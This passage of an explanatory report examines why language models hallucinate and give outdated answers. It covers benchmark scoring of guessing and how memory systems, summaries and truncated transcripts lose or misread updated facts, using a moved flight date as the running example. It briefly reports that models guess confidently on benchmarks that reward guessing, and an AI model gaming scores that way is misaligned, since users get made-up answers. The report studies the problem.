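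The firm replaced the test in October 2026 with a harder version that leaves out questions most models had mastered. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score, in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining costs nothing. This is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a threshold of 0.5. It also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

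The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly has a rate of 100%.

The models that know the most are not the ones that guess least. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions right, and the highest net score, 67, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. That is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-6.2 Astra is second on accuracy, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%, so a model doesn't need to know much to recognise when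 it doesn't know something.

These figures support part of the theory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the test, about a year before the company's newer models reached 4%. Dropping easy questions probably doesn't explain such a large fall, because the rate counts only questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Developers can evidently reduce guessing.

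The same figures suggest that test scores are only part of the explanation, and that differences in how each company trains its models also matter. All the large developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet in autumn 2026 their models' rates ranged from 4% to 59%.

At least one prominent ranking no longer rewards guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that knows half the answers and declines the rest earns 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. If it instead guesses the rest and gets one in five right, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and its total falls to 6.

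None of the questions is about anything a user said, so a 59% rate on difficult questions about law or medicine doesn't mean GPT-6.2 Astra would invent a flight date 59% of the time.

### Guessing a date and choosing the wrong one

A model can check whether the conversation contains a flight date, but it has no list of what its training data contained, so it can't easily tell that it never learned someone's birthday. It can learn from examples to say when the user hasn't given a date, so the bound for patternless facts doesn't imply that it must guess. The reward for guessing is still a plausible cause, as are requests for a complete plan or letter that leave the model to fill the gaps. Both are easier to change than the contents of the training data.

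The theory is much less useful when the user has moved her flight from 12 May to 14 May and the model answers "12 May". It still formally applies, because it counts any invalid reply to a prompt as an error. Kalai and colleagues discuss one error of this kind. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the word was in the prompt. They attribute this to a poor model for the task, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably.

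The experiments on small models suggest that old-value errors arise when the model attends more to the old date than to the new one, often while the new date is still available inside the model. The singleton rate is irrelevant to these errors because the model doesn't need to have seen the date in training.

Penalties for wrong answers would also do little about it. They discourage a model from answering when it is unsure, but a model that is 90% sure of "12 May" would still average 0.6 points by answering if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. In Chattaraj and Raj's test of updated values, wrong answers hardly ever contained any sign of doubt.

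A penalty for wrong answers could leave a user who did give the date worse off. If a model has found "14 May" in the transcript but is only 60% sure that it is the latest date, a penalty of 3 makes "I don't know" the better answer, so the model tells her it doesn't know a date she gave twice. Asking "Is it still 14 May?" would help her more, but a test that scores only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" gives no extra credit for the question.

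## What goes wrong when the transcript is cut, summarised or stored as notes

A model can use only the text that the application sends, and applications often send less than the whole conversation. A chat may outgrow the context window, long inputs cost more, and a user who opens a new chat expects the model to draw on the old one. The application then has to select what to keep, which can cause errors that no model could avoid.

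### Where the flight date can go missing

Suppose the user gives the date of her flight as 12 May in her third message, writes "it's moved to the 14th" in her fortieth, and mentions the conference on 16 May in her sixtieth. Applications shorten such a conversation in four main ways, often in combination:

- They drop the oldest turns. If the application keeps everything from the tenth message on, the model receives the new date without the old one, which suits this question perfectly. If it keeps everything from the fiftieth, both flight dates are gone and 16 May is the only date left.
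- They summarise. A summary might say that she is travelling to a conference in mid-May, which is true but doesn't answer the question. It might also merge the two events and put the flight on 16 May. A summary written before the fortieth message will say 12 May until something replaces it.
- They extract facts into a store. A model writes short notes such as "flight: 12 May". To update that note, it has to work out that "it" means the flight. Otherwise the store gains a stray note about the 14th and keeps the old one.
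- They fetch a few notes or old messages for each question. The search may miss the update, or it may return both dates and leave the model to choose.

Notes have size limits too. Claude Code loads only the beginning of a long notes file into a new session, so a correction near the end of the file won't be in the context at the start.

### Memory systems and the transcript on the same questions

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares four memory systems with putting the transcript itself in the context. Mem0 extracts short facts. Letta has a second model maintain a set of notes. HippoRAG 2 builds a graph of names and facts to guide its search, but returns the original passages. MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, stores each message as the user or assistant wrote it. GPT-5.6 Luna answered all the questions with reasoning switched off.

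The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BEAM, the benchmark that has updates and contradictions in the same conversations. An answer counted as correct if it earned at least half marks, so these figures aren't comparable with BEAM's own average scores.

| Question about | Length in tokens | Transcript | HippoRAG 2 | MilaMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated fact | 100,000 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
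| A stated fact | 500,000 | 15.7 | 75.7 | 61.4 |
| A stated fact | 1 million | 18.6 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| An updated fact | 100,000 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
| An updated fact | 500,000 | 15.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| An updated fact | 1 million | 2.9 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| A contradiction | 100,000 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| A contradiction | 500,000 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| A contradiction | 1 million | 2.9 | 37.1 | 31.4 |

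The model in the transcript column didn't receive the longer transcripts in full, so its collapse at those lengths can't be attributed to reading more text. It took in about 117,000 tokens per question at the shortest length and 122,000 at both of the others, so it can have seen only about a quarter of the 500,000-token conversations and an eighth of the longest ones. Goel and colleagues write in one place that this condition includes the whole history, but elsewhere that it returns the most recent entries within a fixed token budget, which fits the token counts.

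The limit may have come from the test rather than the model, since OpenAI has tested the related GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations of up to a million tokens. The text reportedly still contained evidence for 85% to 89% of the questions, which seems high after such a deep cut but is possible if a single supporting message was enough to count.

The lower rows of that column are best read as measuring how much dropping the oldest turns hurts a model's performance. They don't show how well a model would do with the full conversation.

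The comparison is fairer on LongMemEval, where the histories are about 115,000 tokens long. The transcript contained evidence for 94.4% of the questions, but the model answered only 51.0% correctly from it, compared with 73.2% using MilaMem. On facts the user had stated in a single chat, it scored 65.7% with the transcript and 98.6% with HippoRAG. Most of the errors with the transcript must have occurred when the model read it, because the evidence was usually there. A model that answers without reasoning evidently does better with a few relevant passages than with the whole transcript.

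Giving the model the transcript also produced the highest score on two other tests. On STALE, which tests unannounced changes, it scored 69.8%, compared with 56.5% for the best memory system. But this evaluation put the three STALE questions in one conversation, whereas the original test kept them separate. The question about whether the old fact still held may therefore have alerted the model before it reached the question with the false premise.

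On LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations, the scores were 93.8% and 89.4%. The grading rules there accept any date within 14 days of the right one, so for a flight on 14 May, "12 May", "16 May" and "21 May" would all pass.

GPT-4o mini graded the answers in all these tests, and Goel and colleagues did not check its grades against human ones. They also ran each system only once, so small differences between systems' scores mean little.

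The clearest advantage of a memory system is its lower running cost. On LongMemEval, the answering model cost about 2.6 cents per question with the transcript and at most 0.14 cents with a memory system. These figures exclude the cost of building the memory store, and HippoRAG took about 25 minutes per history to build one.

### Notes compared with a search of the original messages

HippoRAG and MilaMem keep the user's own words, and both did better on BEAM overall than Mem0 and Letta, which rewrite them. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference directly by comparing six systems that write notes or summaries with a plain search of the original messages.

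On LongMemEval, the best search of the original messages produced 78.0% correct answers, while the best memory system, LightMem, produced 64.0%. On BEAM's shortest conversations, the scores were much closer, at 56.2% and 53.9%. With a weaker search model, the LongMemEval score for original messages dropped to 63.2%, slightly below LightMem's, so a memory system can look good simply because its makers compared it with a poor search.

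The researchers then gave every method the same search model and 1,000 tokens of space in the context. For each type of question, the table shows the best of three ways of searching the original messages and the best of the six memory systems.

| Benchmark and question type | Original messages | Memory system |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, fact stated by the user | 98.4 | 90.6 |
| LongMemEval, updated fact | 88.9 | 79.2 |
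| LongMemEval, fact never stated | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| BEAM, stated fact | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| BEAM, updated fact | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| BEAM, contradiction | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| BEAM, fact never stated | 61.2 | 76.2 |

Taking the best of six memory systems favours them over the three searches, which get fewer chances at a high score, but the memory systems still lose on updated facts, which they are meant to handle well. Their clearest advantage is in declining to answer when the user never gave the information, possibly because a sparse store contains fewer passages that look like an answer. HyperMem, the best at declining on BEAM, scored only 40.1% over all question types in its original configuration.

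Zhou and colleagues also report that a model given the transcript scored 22.2% and 24.4% on the two benchmarks. These scores are no better a guide to how well models do with full transcripts than the ones from *HEAMS*, because they capped the text at 100,000 tokens, less than a typical history in either benchmark, and used a fairly small Qwen model to answer.

### Lost in storage, not fetched, or misread

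A memory system can give a wrong answer because the store lost the fact, the search failed to fetch it, or the model misread what it received. Zhou and colleagues separated these causes by skipping the search. BEAM records which messages support each answer, so they could give the model exactly those messages or the notes that a system had made from them.

| Source of the text | All questions | Stated facts | Updated facts |
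|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 77.7 | 88.9 | 72.5 |
| MemoryBank | 79.5 | 88.5 | 71.2 |
| A-Mem | 78.8 | 88.2 | 72.5 |
| LightMem | 68.5 | 75.6 | 53.8 |
| SimpleMem | 62.1 | 71.5 | 41.2 |
| Mem0 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 32.5 |
| HyperMem | 55.0 | 47.9 | 37.5 |

On questions about updated facts, the model lost 27.5 points to reading errors even when given only the right messages. With Mem0's notes it lost another 40 points, which better search could not recover. Most of the systems that lost information lost more on updates than on stated facts, as one would expect if the note-taking model often fails to connect a change with the fact it changes. Each of these columns covers 40 questions, though, so differences of a few points could be chance.

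MemoryBank lost almost nothing in storage because it keeps the original exchanges alongside its summaries. Its problem was retrieval, and even with the best search settings, its overall score was 21 to 22 points below the figure in the table. The gap was about the same for A-Mem and for searching all the original messages.

How much is lost in storage also depends on which model writes the notes. When GPT-4o mini wrote Mem0's notes instead of the Qwen model, Mem0's ordinary score on BEAM rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. That was still below the 56.2% scored with the original messages, and the other five systems' scores changed much less or got worse.

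### Weeks and months of changes

Most memory tests change a fact once or twice. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark in which simulated users keep changing their preferences, tasks and goals over a week, a month or three months. Models must recall facts, reason about them (for example, to work out how much of a grocery budget is left) and make recommendations.

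Its score, called forgetting-aware memory accuracy, takes marks off for outdated information:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of facts on the marking list that are outdated. For the flight, the list would have one required date, 14 May, and one outdated date, 12 May, so λ is 0.5. The answer "14 May" scores 1, and an answer that gives both dates as current scores 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. "12 May" and "You have not told me" both score 0, so the score can't be used to distinguish an old-value error from a false denial. The measure may also penalise a helpful reply such as "14 May, moved from 12 May", which LongMemEval would accept.

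Memory systems recalled much less as the history grew. On a scale from 0 to 100, A-Mem's score for recalling facts fell from 71.8 after a week to 40.8 after three months, and MemoBase's fell from 43.6 to 15.2. They also reused outdated facts more often. The penalty for this took away 13% of LangMem's total marks after a week and 34% after three months.

The four language models that worked without a memory system, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 20 to 28 for recalling facts from a week of chats. Uddin and colleagues gave them as much of the history as their context windows allowed, but the longer histories didn't fit in full. The models' penalty for outdated facts also shrank over time, because they couldn't reuse old facts they had never received.

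The scores are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would do with an ordinary user, because the simulated users had about 22 chats a day, far more than most people have, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for all six memory systems. The researchers' analysis of 75 wrong answers is more useful. In 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, the system had used an outdated preference. In 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors, it had retrieved only some of the facts it needed.

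### What an outdated note does to the answer

When stored notes contain both the old and new dates of a flight, a search for that flight will probably find both. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the harm this does. They gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. One version contained the current fact and three unrelated facts. The other swapped one of the unrelated facts for the outdated one.

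Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when the outdated fact was left out. When it was included, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%, and every wrong answer gave the outdated value. The models were given the current fact and the rule for choosing it each time, so these were reading errors. Removing outdated facts from the store would have prevented them.

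The effect may not be the same size for flight dates, because the statements were artificial and often contradicted common knowledge. In one, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* changes from Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote it, to Thomas Kyd. The models' training therefore often favoured the outdated value, whereas nothing in a model's training favours 12 May over 14 May.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) examines a related arrangement, in which an application leaves an outdated document unchanged and places corrections beside it. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions using a 6,000-token text with one outdated fact and 1 to 512 short updates, exactly one of which corrected that fact. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered wrongly from the old text and correctly from a corrected version.

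When there was only one correction, the model used it about 34% of the time on questions that required combining two facts. With 512 updates, this fell to 9%. The model did much better on simple questions, which are closer to asking for a flight date. Its accuracy on these was about 63% with one update and 80% with 32.

The wording of the correction strongly affected whether the model used it. On the questions that combined two facts, the model used the new fact 44.4% of the time when the note stated it plainly, and 92.4% of the time when the note repeated the question and labelled the answer as the verified current finding. A developer could copy this by storing "Which day is the user's flight? 14 May" instead of "moved to the 14th". But the model accepted a false value in the same format 87.7% of the time, so the format also makes a wrong note more dangerous.

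### Marking a fact as superseded

These results suggest that when a change is plainly announced, the application should work out which fact is current before the model answers. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend retiring outdated facts or marking them as inactive, but they didn't test either. Shepard tested a version of the first. With 512 updates, sending only the newest update for each fact raised use of the correction from 9% to 22%. The outdated document was still in the context, which probably limited the gain. The gain was much larger in *TEPA*, where the store itself kept only the latest value.

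When a model classifies a new message as contradicting an old one, MilaMem labels the old one as superseded, and a search that matches the old text returns the new text instead. MilaMem scored higher than HippoRAG, which has no such step, on LongMemEval's updated facts (82.1% to 74.4%) and on the shortest BEAM conversations, but slightly lower on the longer ones. The two systems differ in too many other ways for these results to show how much the label helps.

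When both values stay in the context, a written label on the old one can also help. Such a label helped Qwen2.5-7B in the Berkeley group's conversations, but the model still gave the old value about a quarter of the time. It is safer for the application to archive the old value and keep it out of the context. If the user never said which of the two values is right, though, the model still needs to see both.

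Telling an assistant about a change doesn't guarantee that its memory store will reflect it. In tests by Goel and colleagues, simulated users changed one fact and asked the assistant to forget another. MilaMem carried out 47% of the requests to forget and Letta 19%, while the other systems, as the researchers had connected them, carried out none. No system scored above 3.7% on questions about the changes. These questions were hard because they were about facts that depended on the changed one, such as a taxi booking that depends on a flight. The marking was also strict, and an answer that mentioned both the old and the new value failed. The systems had also stored their own earlier answers, which repeated the old value.

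### Filtering what goes into the store

Notes can also be false from the start if the note-taking model misreads a message. A false note is worse than a single false reply because the application may fetch it repeatedly. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes checking each note before storing it. A model gives the note five ratings, each from 0 to 1, for how well the source text supports it. The application stores the note only if the average is at least 0.7. If the ratings for "flight: 21 May" were 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be 0.2 and the application would reject the note.

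The filter worked almost perfectly on short artificial texts. It was much less effective on two sets of real conversations into which the researchers had planted one false statement for every true one. In the harder set, it rejected 42% of the true facts and let through about 30% of the false ones. In the other set, it kept 93% of the true facts but let through more than half of the false ones.

In the tests on real conversations, the filter compared each new statement with the notes already in the store. A user's change of plan contradicts those notes as much as a false note does, so such a filter might reject "my flight is on 14 May" because an earlier note gives the date as 12 May. Zhang and Li's test included no genuine updates, so it can't show how often this would happen.

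Filters that apply a user's privacy rules have a similar drawback. When Goel and colleagues added one to MilaMem, the filter blocked 81 of the 96 facts that the user had asked MilaMem not to keep, but also 164 of the 1,056 that it was allowed to keep.

### Telling a storage error from a reading error

A developer can find the cause by following the date from the transcript to the answer:

1. Check the store. If it has no record of 14 May, or has attached that date to the wrong event, the error arose in storage.
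2. Check the exact text of the call to the model. If the store has the right date but the call doesn't, the search failed to fetch it, or the application cut it to save space.
3. If the call contains the right date and the answer is still wrong, the model misread its context. An outdated note in the same call may have made this more likely.
4. Send the model only the user's original messages about the flight and ask again. If it now answers correctly, cleaning up the context will probably help more than changing the model.

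This requires keeping a log of complete calls, because a log of questions and answers can't separate the first three cases.

A user has fewer tools, but if the application has a page that lists what it remembers, she can look for the flight there. Asking the chatbot what it has stored is less reliable. When Goel and colleagues tested such requests, the systems scored between 65.9% and 84.0% on completeness and accuracy.

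She can also open a new chat with memory switched off, paste in her original messages about the flight and ask which day the flight is. If the model repeatedly answers "14 May", it can use the update correctly, and the earlier mistake probably came from what the application had stored, fetched or left out. If it still answers "12 May", better notes alone won't solve the problem.
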